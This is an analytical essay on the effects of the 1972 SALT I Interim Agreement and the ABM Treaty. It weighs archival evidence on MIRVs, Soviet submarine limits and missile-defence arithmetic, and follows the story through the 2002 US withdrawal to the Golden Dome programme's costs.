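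The agreement did not cover mobile ICBMs. The Americans had wanted to ban them, but dropped the demand six days before the signing and said only that they would consider deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The agreement also left out bombers. Moscow wanted to count every American aircraft that could reach Soviet territory, including tactical aircraft in Europe, but not its own medium-range missiles aimed at Western Europe. The United States then had about 450 B-52s, and the Soviet Union had about 190 heavy bombers.

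### Why the agreement left out MIRVs

The agreement's most important omission was MIRVs. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016), a history drawing on American archives, reports that there were several chances to ban them but that the White House did not want to.

To be verifiable, a ban on MIRVs had to take effect before flight testing was finished. American officials assumed that satellites and radar could monitor a halt to flight tests. Once a country had finished testing, however, outsiders could learn how many warheads a deployed missile carried only by inspecting it, and Moscow refused inspections. The United States had begun testing MIRVs in August 1968, which left little time for a simple test ban.

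In 1969 Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, proposed that both sides "stop where we are" by freezing launchers and banning both MIRVs and missile defences. If an agreement left some weapons unrestricted, Smith warned, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency expected that the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each SS-9 by 1978, so 400 of these missiles could send 3,200 warheads against 1,000 Minuteman silos. Even Melvin Laird, the defence secretary and a firm supporter of missile defence, agreed for some months that a ban was in the American interest, but he turned against it in September.

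The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a moratorium on tests throughout. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that it would limit his options, and Nixon forbade Smith to propose it to the Soviets.

Both sides did offer a MIRV ban in April 1970, on terms the other could not accept:

- The American offer banned testing and deployment but allowed production, and it required on-site inspection.
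- The Soviet offer banned production and deployment but allowed testing, and it had no inspection.

The American terms would have barred the Soviet Union from starting tests, while the United States kept what it had learned from 20 months of testing. The Soviet terms would have allowed Moscow to catch up on testing, and Washington would have had no way to check whether the Soviets were also building the weapons.

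The administration later told Congress that it had tried to limit MIRVs and that the Soviet counterproposal had defeated the effort. Kieninger argues instead that Kissinger added inspections because they would guarantee a Soviet refusal, while the offer would satisfy a Congress that wanted a ban. Nixon's private remarks support this reading. In October 1969 he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue on which "we really want to hold the line". It is less clear that Moscow would have agreed to better terms. The Soviet delegation did not raise the subject either in the first round of talks, held in Helsinki in late 1969. By the end of summer 1970 the Americans had finished their main MIRV tests and begun deploying the missiles.

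SALT I compares poorly with a hypothetical treaty banning MIRVs, but that comparison does not show what would have happened without a treaty.

### Warheads under the freeze

At the end of 1972 the United States had about three times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, Kissinger's deputy, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, to explain why having fewer missiles than the Soviet Union was no cause for alarm. Haig calculated that the 1,710 missiles the agreement allowed the United States would carry about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side.

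The American figure was more than 1,300 too low, by Norris and Cochran's count for 1978. The Soviet figure held only until MIRVs began to arrive in 1974. Extending Podvig's count for 1976 by about 500 warheads a year gives roughly 3,000 on Soviet ICBMs when the agreement expired in 1977 and 4,500 in 1980, which is reasonably consistent with Norris and Cochran's 5,302 for 1981. By this estimate, the warheads on Soviet ICBMs alone passed Haig's figure for the whole Soviet missile force in about 1979.

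Kieninger concludes that SALT I "spurred the arms race", but this is hard to accept for warheads, because both governments were already committed to MIRVs. The United States began deploying Minuteman III 21 months before the signing, and the CIA had seen the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme in 1969. The agreement may have strengthened Moscow's existing case for MIRVs, since the freeze on launchers left adding warheads to each missile as one of the few ways to expand an arsenal.

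### The administration's baseline

The clearest statement of the official case is in the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), a document marked secret in which Kissinger's office set out how to answer the agreement's critics. The *Notes* advise officials to compare the agreement "not with an ideal agreement but with the situation we would face" without one.

The submarine projection in the notes starts from the Soviet fleet at the time. Kissinger's office put that fleet, including boats under construction, at about 41, the size of the American fleet. At the rate assumed in the notes, eight or nine boats a year, the Soviet Union would add 40 to 45 in five years and could then have 80 to 85 modern boats with more than 1,000 missiles. The limit was 62 boats and 950 missiles.

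Kissinger's office was much less confident about land-based missiles. It conceded in the notes that the Soviets perhaps did not intend to go above the number of ICBMs they already had, and claimed only that they now could not do so for five years without breaking the agreement. The treaty effect on ICBM launchers might therefore be zero.

According to the notes, the agreement affected no American offensive programme then under way. The United States had no plans for more land-based missiles, and its next submarine was years away. Marshall Wright, who handled relations with Congress at the State Department, warned Haig that it would not help to point out that the Soviets had an active programme and the Americans did not. He thought this argument would persuade only the most sophisticated 5 percent of Americans, and that the rest would ask why the United States had no programme if it needed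 one.

### The critics' reply

William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had advised the American delegation until 1971, made the opposing case to the Senate Armed Services Committee that July. In *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* (1972), he argued that the agreement should be compared with the balance when the talks began. In November 1969 the Soviet Union had about 1,040 ICBM launchers and had just begun to deploy modern missile submarines. By May 1971 it reportedly had about 1,450 ICBMs and 400 SLBMs, built or under construction. The agreement allowed it over 1,600 ICBMs and up to 950 SLBMs. Van Cleave said the threat had doubled in two and a half years of talks.

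This comparison shows how much of the buildup an earlier freeze, in 1969, would have prevented. It does not show how large the Soviet force would have been in 1977 without an agreement. Van Cleave also told the senators that Moscow had never shown interest in an agreement at the 1969 levels, which suggests that it would not have accepted such a freeze.

Van Cleave's other, better argument challenged the administration's estimate of what the Soviets would have built without the agreement. To defend the agreement, the administration was now suggesting that they would have built 1,000 more ICBMs in five years and a fleet of more than 90 modern submarines. Yet the Pentagon's last two annual reports had described Soviet ICBM construction as coming to a stop. The 1971 report projected that Soviet submarines could number 50 by mid-1975, and the 1972 report projected 41 or 42 by the end of 1973.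 Van Cleave calculated that, at eight new submarines a year, those figures implied 66 to 69 by 1977.

| Baseline for 1977 | Modern Soviet submarines | Excess over the limit of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Administration's public case, as Van Cleave reported it | over 90 | over 28 |
| Kissinger's office | 80 to 85 | 18 to 23 |
| Pentagon report of 1972, extended by Van Cleave | about 69 | 7 |
| Pentagon report of 1971, extended by Van Cleave | 66 | 4 |

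Much of the gap between 69 and 85 probably comes from counting different things. Kissinger's office counted about 41 boats in May 1972 by including unfinished ones, and the Pentagon expected about that many at the end of 1973, when the unfinished ones would have joined the fleet. The projection of 80 to 85 therefore probably also includes boats that would still have been under construction in 1977. The State Department read the limit of 62 as applying to operational submarines, and Van Cleave found no limit on how many more Moscow could have under construction when the agreement ended. If only operational boats are counted, the agreement's effect would then be closer to four to seven boats than 20, or about 60 to 110 launchers at 16 missiles per boat.

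Neither side's forecast deserves much trust. Van Cleave reminded the committee that official projections had regularly shown the Soviet buildup levelling off at numbers it later exceeded. That record is equally a reason to doubt the administration's sudden confidence and the low Pentagon figures that Van Cleave preferred. Senator Henry Jackson asked whether officials had bent their estimates to defend the agreement, and Van Cleave said he had no way of knowing.

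### What Moscow dismantled

The best evidence that the limits were binding comes from a dozen years later. In October 1984 the Federation of American Scientists' *Taunting Pandora* (1984) listed the weapons the Soviet Union had given up to stay within SALT I, whose limits both countries went on observing after 1977. The Federation was campaigning to preserve the SALT limits and had a reason to make them look effective, but the items on its list are specific:

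- more than 200 old SS-7 and SS-8 ICBM launchers, dismantled since 1974 to make room for new submarines
- ten Yankee-class submarines with 160 missiles, dismantled to make room for newer Delta and Typhoon boats
- all 308 SS-9s, replaced by the SS-18
- about 510 of the 1,030 SS-11s, replaced by the SS-17 and SS-19

The Soviets did not always dismantle old launchers on time. By early 1976 they were supposed to have dismantled 51 to offset new submarines, but they were late with 41 of them. They admitted this before the Americans raised it. They promised to finish by 1 June and to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until they had, and they kept both promises.

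The episode also gives a rough idea of how fast the Soviet fleet was growing. If Moscow had been required to retire only 51 old launchers by then, it had about 790 at sea, 160 short of its ceiling of 950. The Pentagon's 1971 projection, continued at eight boats a year with 16 missiles each, implies about 880, so the Soviets were building more slowly than even the lower American forecast. They may have slowed because they now had to retire an old launcher for each new one past the 740th, or they may never have meant to keep up the pace. In either case, the ceiling was not yet limiting them in 1976 and began to do so only around the time the agreement expired, or later.

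The Federation found that the agreement had relatively little effect on American forces. The United States dismantled six Polaris submarines to make room for its first Trident boats, but the Navy had already stopped using them as missile submarines. The closest thing to an American concession was the retirement of 52 Titan missiles in the mid-1980s.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

Each item on the Federation's list needs its own test, because the rival explanations fit some much better than others.

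The replacement of SS-9s and SS-11s is the weakest evidence that SALT constrained Moscow. The Federation wrote that SALT had forced Moscow to remove these missiles, but a government that wants new missiles at the lowest price will put them in silos it already has. Podvig's evidence on silo costs suggests that Moscow reasoned this way. In 1972, Jackson and Van Cleave had agreed that fitting new missiles into old silos could absorb virtually all of the Soviet Union's ICBM production capacity, with or without SALT.

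The American record supports the same conclusion. The United States stopped adding ICBMs in 1968, four years before the freeze, and increased its warheads by putting MIRVs on missiles in its existing silos. Moscow could well have stopped adding ICBMs for the same reason without the freeze, once its own MIRVs were ready.

Bargaining among the Soviet design bureaus may explain the variety of new missiles, but it does not explain why the total number of launchers stayed the same. Bureaus competing for orders usually push the total up.

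The agreement's effect on the old SS-7s and SS-8s is harder to judge. They were large missiles in poorly protected launchers, as Kissinger's office observed, and no one would have kept them for long. The negotiators seem to have sized the trading rule around them. The gap between 740 and 950 is 210, and Kieninger's figure for the Soviet ICBM ceiling, 1,607, less the 1,398 ICBMs that Podvig counts in the 1980s, is 209. Moscow apparently traded in every old launcher it had. The agreement probably determined when they were removed. The delay in 1976 suggests that the Soviet military was in no hurry to lose them, though it could also have happened if the ministry merely found the work a nuisance.

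Neither silo costs nor design-bureau politics can explain why Moscow gave up the ten Yankee submarines. The Soviet Union had only begun to deploy the class in the late 1960s, so even the oldest boats were about 15 years old when the Federation counted them. Moscow gave up 160 launchers at sea while it was still building new submarines, as one would expect if the agreement's limit was constraining it. It may instead have retired the older boats because the newer ones carried longer-range missiles and needed crews. But the Soviets had also wanted room for more submarines. Before the signing, their chief negotiator declared that if America's NATO allies enlarged their own missile submarine fleets, Moscow would have the right to a corresponding increase. The Americans rejected this claim, which Moscow would have had little reason to make if it had been content with 62 boats.

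Moscow also had a motive to accept a real limit. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr 2001) shows from archival records that Nixon and Kissinger treated the American missile-defence programme as a bargaining chip to win concessions on Soviet offensive missiles.

Downs and colleagues' judgment that SALT I was shallow is right for the American force and probably for Soviet silos. It applies less well to the submarine limits, which seem to have led Moscow to give up some boats it would otherwise have built or kept. That effect was still small beside the growth the agreement allowed. The ten Yankee submarines carried 160 missiles, while Soviet ICBMs gained about 3,400 warheads between 1975 and 1981 alone.

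### Moving the competition towards quality

Some historians think this was roughly what American leaders intended. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, points out that governments may use arms control to gain an advantage, as well as to disarm or make war less likely. A government seeking an advantage tries to limit the weapons its rival builds well and leave unrestricted those it builds better itself, and it treats the agreement as a temporary tool. In a memo of May 1969, Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Maurer's book *Competitive Arms Control* argues that a central purpose of SALT for American leaders was to steer the nuclear competition towards areas of American strength.

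Green's *The Revolution that Failed* addresses a related puzzle, which is why the superpowers kept competing through a decade of prominent talks that were supposed to end their rivalry. According to a review published by the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, Green argues that American leaders deliberately paired peacetime competition with arms control. Perkovich's review for the Arms Control Association, also titled *The Revolution That Failed*, calls the theory Green attacks a straw man but finds the archival material on American policy debates revealing.

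The terms fit this account closely. Kissinger's office wrote that the United States could not compete with the Soviets in numbers of missiles before 1978, and the agreement ran until October 1977. It stopped launcher construction, which only the Soviet Union was doing, but did not limit MIRVs, bombers or the new submarine and bomber programmes, where the United States was ahead or expected to be. Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the agreement had "confined the competition with the Soviet Union to the area of technology", where he saw a significant American advantage.

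Some of this was salesmanship aimed at conservatives who disliked the numbers. But the 1969 memo was private, as was Nixon's remark to his military chiefs in August 1971 that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves". Smith and Secretary of State William Rogers, by contrast, wanted to halt the competition, and Maurer's own account of the talks describes a compromise among officials who disagreed about what arms control was for.

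Kieninger, working from much the same archives, calls the strategy the "MIRV mistake" because Nixon and Kissinger misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own MIRVs. By 1986 the American lead in strategic warheads had shrunk to 1.2 to one. The Defense Department's official history describes the new Soviet missiles, which were bigger, more accurate and MIRVed, as a real threat to Minuteman even though they fell under the SALT limits. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, recounts that Nitze, who had represented the Pentagon in the talks, later used charts of missile payload to argue that SALT had failed to stop the Soviet buildup.

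Both complaints concern weapons that the agreement did not limit and that Moscow could have built without it. The Americans lost most of their lead in warheads, but without the agreement they would probably have lost it anyway and also faced a somewhat larger Soviet submarine fleet.

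## The ABM Treaty

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, on the same day as the Interim Agreement. According to its preamble, limits on ABM systems would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". An estimate of the treaty's effect therefore has to include both how many interceptors each side would have built without it and how many warheads the other side would have added to get past them.

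### What the treaty allowed and what each side built

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred each country from defending its whole territory. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. According to NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear dangers, the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, which kept a country from merging them into one larger shield.

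The negotiators also limited radars, because a nationwide defence needs large radars, which take years to build and are visible to satellites. Each side could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

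In July 1974 a protocol reduced each country's limit from two sites to one. The United States kept the site at its silo field at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the Soviet Union kept the one at Moscow. Each could switch to the other kind of site only once.

The American programme had been shrinking for years. In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, announced Sentinel, a thin defence of the whole country against the few missiles China might soon have. Nixon replaced it in March 1969 with Safeguard, which was mainly meant to protect ICBM silos. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, report that the change cut the planned number of sites from 17 to 12. Only the Grand Forks site opened, with 30 long-range Spartan interceptors and 70 short-range Sprints, all with nuclear warheads. It operated from October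 1975 to February 1976, when Congress stopped paying for it.

The Soviet system around Moscow had 64 launchers in 1972. The rebuilt system, which entered service in 1995, had 100, the most the treaty allowed.

### How a defence can add warheads

McNamara and many scientists opposed a large American defence because they expected the Soviet Union to answer it with more missiles. Their reasoning, which McNamara called the "action-reaction phenomenon", goes like this:

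1. A nuclear power wants to be sure that enough of its warheads would reach the other country to deter an attack, even if the other side struck first.
2. A defence lowers the number that would arrive.
3. The first country adds warheads until enough of them would get through again.
4. The other country cannot be sure that the extra warheads are only for retaliation, so it adds weapons of its own.

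A missile defence therefore looks threatening even though it kills nobody. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, told senators in 1969 that Moscow could have seen Sentinel as a way to protect American cities from whatever Soviet missiles survived an American surprise attack. Maurer explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that this is why advocates of stability class an effective missile defence as an offensive weapon.

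How strong the pressure is at step 3 depends on the size of the defence. Take an attacker with 2,500 warheads, about the number of Soviet strategic warheads in 1972. Assume that every interceptor can reach every warhead, and that each interceptor has the same chance *p* of destroying its target, whatever the others do. If there are more warheads than interceptors, the defender does best to fire one interceptor at each of as many warheads as it can, and on average it destroys

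warheads destroyed = *p* × number of interceptors

A single site of 100 interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.5, would destroy about 50 of 2,500 attacking warheads. The attacker could make up the loss by adding 50 warheads.

A nationwide defence with 5,000 interceptors could fire two at each of 2,500 warheads. At the same kill probability, a quarter of the warheads survive both shots, so 625 arrive. To get 2,500 through, the attacker has to double its force to 5,000, because the defender then has only one shot at each warhead and misses half of them.

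| Interceptors | Kill probability | Warheads that arrive out of 2,500 | Warheads to add so that 2,500 arrive | Warheads to add so that 400 arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 2,450 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 2,420 | 80 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 625 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.8 | 100 | 4,000 | about 830 |

The last two columns differ because they assume different attackers. One attacker insists on keeping all the destructive power it had before the defence was built. The other believes that 400 arriving warheads are enough to deter anyone, so it hardly needs to react unless the defence is both nationwide and effective.

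The attacker needs a much larger force if it fears losing most of its warheads before it can launch. Suppose only 500 warheads, one in five, would survive a first strike. A site with 100 interceptors would still stop only 50 of them. The nationwide defence could fire ten interceptors at each warhead and, at a kill probability of 0.5, would probably let at most one through. To land 400 against that defence, the attacker would need 2,050 surviving warheads, and so a total force of about 10,250. Most of the pressure to build comes from this case, and military planners tend to plan for it.

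McNamara's other argument was about cost. He told Congress in 1966 that the extra cost to the Soviets of offsetting a defence would be "substantially less than the extra cost to us". Once warheads outnumber interceptors, the attacker needs *p* extra warheads to offset each new interceptor, where *p* is the probability that an interceptor destroys a warhead. If *p* is 0.5, defence is cheaper only if a warhead costs more than two interceptors, including their share of the radar costs. MIRVs made each added warhead cheaper, and decoys cost less than warheads.

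These calculations overstate how well the defence would work. Interceptors would not fail independently if the same decoy fooled all of them, and an attacker could destroy the radars first or send its warheads at one region. Under any of these assumptions, though, a system of the size the treaty allowed gives a large nuclear power little reason to add weapons.

### What the United States would have built

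The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* from Kissinger's office told officials that the full Safeguard system could not pass Congress "under any circumstances" and that the four-site version tended to win support only as a "bargaining chip". Hard-site defence, a cheaper way to protect silos, was still a concept and years from deployment. Officials were to argue that Safeguard would have stayed limited in any case.

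The Senate's voting record supports the office's account, although the office was trying to promote the treaty and the White House had an interest in making the American sacrifice look small. In August 1969, five months after the programme began, the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop Safeguard.

Without the treaty, the United States would realistically have had between zero and four sites in the mid-1970s. If each site had held 100 interceptors, as Grand Forks did, four sites would have had 400. The treaty allowed the 100 at Grand Forks, so it prevented at most about 300. The twelve-site system that critics of the treaty sometimes have in mind was never likely.

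The baseline's place in that range depends on what "no treaty" means. If the talks had never started, Safeguard's supporters would have lost the argument that kept the program going in Congress, and it might have ended sooner. They would have had a new argument for four or more sites if the talks had collapsed in 1972. The office itself advised that an ABM race would run "great risks that we would not get political support".

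The treaty influenced Congress's decision to close Grand Forks in 1976, so the closure does not settle the case for a low baseline. By then the limit of 100 interceptors had made the site nearly useless against a Soviet force that was about to deploy thousands of MIRVed warheads. A larger system might have had more support in Congress.

The treaty could also have held back later programmes. President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983 included weapons in space, which Article V banned. Yet according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate*, technical problems and high costs particularly hampered its plans for orbit. After the United States left the treaty in 2002, it built 44 interceptors in Alaska and California over the next 15 years. That was fewer than the 100 the treaty would have let it keep at Grand Forks, but the treaty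 had prevented a defence of the whole country, even a small one.

### What the Soviet Union would have built

Kissinger's office described a much more ambitious Soviet programme, telling officials that the Soviets were "in full production" of ABMs and "could have deployed a comprehensive system" without an agreement. The second claim is about Soviet capacity and gives little indication of what Moscow intended.

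The system the Soviet Union built around Moscow suggests a smaller baseline. The Soviet military finished 64 launchers, fewer than it had planned. The launchers depended on a few large radars, which an attacker could destroy or blind with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. At a kill probability of 0.5, 64 interceptors would have stopped 32 of the several thousand warheads in the American force. Bernard Feld, a physicist at MIT, called the system "ineffective and obsolete" in 1969.

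Soviet military budgets were secret, so outside estimates of the system's cost are little more than guesses. When McNamara argued against missile defences in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, conceded that a defensive system might cost more than an offensive one, but said it was "intended not for killing people but for saving human lives".

That answer is the best evidence for a high baseline, because a government that believed in defence on principle might have kept building until it had a system that worked. But Soviet leaders had changed their position considerably by 1972, most likely because they had seen how poorly their own system performed and feared a race against better American technology.

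The rebuilt Moscow system had exactly 100 launchers, the most the treaty allowed, so the limit probably stopped the Soviet Union from adding more around the capital. But Russia did not go above 100 after the limit ended in 2002, and within a few years it had retired the long-range interceptors and kept the 68 short-range ones. This is only partial evidence that the limit had stopped mattering, because Russia was much poorer than the Soviet Union had been and was putting money into mobile air-defence systems with some ability to intercept missiles.

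Even this weak system provoked a reaction from Britain as well as the United States. Kissinger's office expected critics of the treaty to object that the Moscow defences gave the Soviets some protection against China, Britain and France. Britain had a few dozen missiles at sea and worried that they might not get through to Moscow, so it spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a project that fitted them with decoys and hardened warheads. To make room, it cut the warheads on each missile from three to two, which reduced its total.

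### MIRVs after the limits

The United States had justified MIRVs partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences. If that had been their main purpose, the treaty should have ended the programme, or at least slowed it. But the Air Force kept putting Minuteman III missiles into silos until July 1975, and the Navy kept deploying Poseidon. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974, the year the protocol left the United States with a single ABM site, which had not yet opened.

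This is the most serious objection to the action-reaction account, and the numbers strengthen it. The original treaty allowed the Soviet Union 200 interceptors, which could have stopped at most 200 warheads even if every one had worked. By Norris and Cochran's count, the United States added more than 5,500 warheads to its missiles between 1969 and 1978.

Defenders of the account can say that the factories were already running, and that Washington was hedging in case Moscow left the treaty and built a nationwide defence. American officials did worry about this. Article VI, for example, forbade either side to give other missiles, such as anti-aircraft missiles, the ability to stop ballistic missiles. But even a full hedge against 5,000 Soviet interceptors would have taken only 2,500 extra warheads if each interceptor had a 0.5 chance of destroying a warhead, or 4,000 if the chance was 0.8.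 Hedging could have justified the whole increase only if planners also expected to lose most of their missiles in a first strike, and most of the increase was on submarines, which were the hardest weapons to destroy.

MIRVs probably had uses besides overcoming missile defenses. They let each side cover more targets without building more missiles, and a government that wanted to destroy the other's silos needed them whether or not the silos were defended.

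George Rathjens, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, wrongly predicted in 1971 that with the right ABM agreement the incentive to expand missile forces "or to put MIRVs on them would be much reduced". Herbert Scoville, a former arms control official, made the narrower prediction in March 1972 that the Russians would have "little excuse" to build more ICBM sites if the Americans stopped their ABM programme. The number of Soviet ICBM launchers did stop increasing, but the Interim Agreement and the cost of new silos explain this at least as well as the ABM Treaty does.

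To stop MIRVs, a ban on ABMs would have had to come before the United States began MIRV flight tests in August 1968. The obvious opportunity was the June 1967 meeting at which Kosygin rejected McNamara's argument against ABMs. If Kosygin had agreed, the Pentagon would have lost its best public reason for MIRVs, and opponents in Congress would have found the program easier to attack. But McNamara was also relying on MIRVs to satisfy generals who wanted many more than 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and a ban would not have removed that reason.

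An ABM ban in 1967 would have changed even less on the Soviet side. The Soviet Union was behind in MIRV technology and had good reason to catch up, especially since the new American warheads could threaten its silos. An early ABM ban might have made the American programme smaller or later, but stopping MIRVs altogether would also have required a ban on testing them, which the Nixon White House did not want.

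### The critics' case

Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne wrote their history for the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank whose analysts have long argued for missile defence. They accept that the superpowers influenced each other, but dispute the claim that American programmes drove the arms race and its corollary that American restraint would have brought Soviet restraint.

The treaty is one of Trachtenberg and colleagues' main examples. The United States gave up defending its territory, and the number of Soviet strategic weapons then grew from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. They quote Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". They also cite a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which found that Soviet planners responded to American advances in the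 quality of weapons, while the internal needs of the defence industry drove the number of weapons.

The critics are largely right about restraint. The scientists who expected the Soviet buildup to stop once the American defence was gone misjudged what was driving it, and Podvig's work on the Soviet archives supports the critics' view.

But the figures on Soviet growth compare the years before and after the treaty, so they do not show what the Soviet Union would have built if the United States had gone ahead with a large defence. Trachtenberg and colleagues also contrast the growing Soviet arsenal with a shrinking American stockpile. The total American stockpile did shrink, but American deployed strategic warheads, which a Soviet ABM system would have had to stop, rose by more than half between 1972 and 1986.

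Colonel General Nikolai Detinov, who helped to shape Soviet arms control positions at the defence ministry, thought the treaty had allowed the Soviet Union to have considerably more offensive weapons than it would have had otherwise. The political scientist David Yost suggests that this was because the treaty spared Moscow an expensive competition in missile defence, where the Americans were ahead, and left more money for ICBMs.

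Detinov's opinion deserves some weight because he was there. However, it reached print second-hand, in a memoir-like history by the American general William Odom, who gives no numbers. It also fits awkwardly with Podvig's finding that the Soviet target for ICBM warheads stayed steady. Money saved on interceptors may have helped Moscow reach that target sooner, but there is less reason to think it raised the target.

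McNamara's argument was about cost, while Rathjens's was about restraint. McNamara thought a nationwide defence was a bad purchase because the Soviets could offset it cheaply, which could be true even if they kept building when no defence existed. Trachtenberg and colleagues find it ironic that the United States gave up its defences because it expected a reaction that never had the chance to happen. But nobody built the nationwide defence, so the Soviet buildup under the treaty cannot show whether McNamara was wrong about it. The evidence against Rathjens is much stronger.

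### After the withdrawal

President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the treaty because he said it stopped the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Vladimir Putin called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

Russian warhead numbers kept falling after the ABM Treaty ended. Three weeks before it ended, Putin and Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, which committed both countries to deep cuts. Russia had roughly 5,000 deployed strategic warheads in 2002 and just under 1,800 in early 2026. The withdrawal may still have had an effect, since Russia was short of money, its Soviet missiles were wearing out, and it might have cut further if the ABM Treaty had survived.

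Any such effect was probably small. American interceptors in Alaska and California have destroyed their targets in roughly half of their tests. At that rate, 44 of them would destroy 22 Russian warheads. But Russian planners may have been considering what the Americans could build in 20 years without a treaty.

Russia's clearest reaction to the US withdrawal was to keep MIRVed ICBMs, which START II would have banned. The Russian parliament had ratified START II in 2000 but reserved the right to abandon it if the United States left the ABM Treaty. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. It kept its old MIRVed ICBMs in service for longer and deployed a new one, the Yars, from 2010. Russian officials had linked the two treaties in advance, so they cannot have invented the connection afterwards. But MIRVed missiles were also the cheapest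 way for a poor country to keep up its warhead numbers, so Russia would have been tempted to keep them even if the ABM Treaty had survived.

Putin blamed the withdrawal much more directly in March 2018, when he presented new weapons to the Russian parliament. They included Avangard, a glider that manoeuvres on its way to the target; Sarmat, a heavy ICBM; Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile; and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Russia put the first Avangards into service in 2019 and announced long-range tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025.

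The explanation fits some of these weapons better than others. Burevestnik and Poseidon make little sense except as ways around a missile defence, since Russia has far simpler means of delivering a warhead. Avangard is also designed to evade interceptors, but Soviet engineers began work on such gliders in the 1980s, when the ABM Treaty was in force and the Soviet Union was worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative. Sarmat replaces a Soviet missile built in Ukraine, which Russia would have had to replace anyway.

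Robert Soofer, a Pentagon official in the first Trump administration, went further and said such Russian statements were false and meant to influence American allies and Congress. His claim is too sweeping for the cruise missile and the torpedo, but it is a fair warning about Putin's account as a whole. The weapons match the 1995 study's finding that Moscow responded to American technology more with technology of its own than with greater numbers, and few of them would add many warheads.

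China had a better reason than Russia to add warheads, because the American defence, which Russia could ignore, put China's whole deterrent in doubt. In 2002 China had about 20 ICBMs that could reach all of the United States, each with one warhead. If China launched all 20, the United States could fire two of its 44 interceptors at each, and five warheads would get through. If an American first strike had already destroyed 15 of the missiles, the United States could fire at least eight interceptors at each of the remaining five, and probably none would arrive.

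China did expand its arsenal, but much later. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 by mid-2024, and in 2021 researchers found about 300 new missile silos in satellite images. A direct response to the withdrawal would probably have started sooner than 17 or 18 years later. By then China had also become much richer, was preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, and had reason to fear accurate American missiles as well as interceptors. Missile defence is one plausible cause of the expansion, but most of the others would also have encouraged it, so nobody can say how many of the additional 400 warheads missile defence accounts for.

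### Golden Dome

The United States is now planning the kind of defence the treaty was meant to prevent. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a shield against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", later named Golden Dome. It includes interceptors in orbit, which would have been illegal even to test under Article V.

The programme's first goals are more modest than those in the order. *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first stage would use existing technology to defend against attacks by rogue states and surprise strikes on the country's leaders. The Pentagon plans to finish this stage in 2028. A second stage, using newer technology, is due by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the orbiting interceptors,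 and flight tests should begin in 2027.

Golden Dome's funding is less certain. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the programme's deputy director said in November 2026 that all its funding was under contract, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). For 2027 the Pentagon asked for only $398 million in the regular budget and $17.1 billion through a one-off bill, which the Senate majority leader has called unlikely. The Senate's draft defence budget would instead add $9.4 billion in regular money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*.

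Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would do what the order describes. The Pentagon has refused to brief the office on its design, so the two figures probably describe different systems. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

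The budget office's design allows a modern version of McNamara's calculation. Orbiting interceptors would hit a missile during the three to five minutes its engines burn, but because they circle the earth, most are out of range at any moment. TWZ quotes the office's explanation that it takes 7,800 interceptors to keep about 20 within reach of a launch site, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. The satellites last about five years, and keeping the constellation full for 20 years would cost $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it could engage at once.

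An attacker that added ten missiles could launch 20 together, and the defender would need roughly another 7,800 satellites to keep up. No ICBM costs close to $74 billion, and Russia has more than 300 ICBMs.

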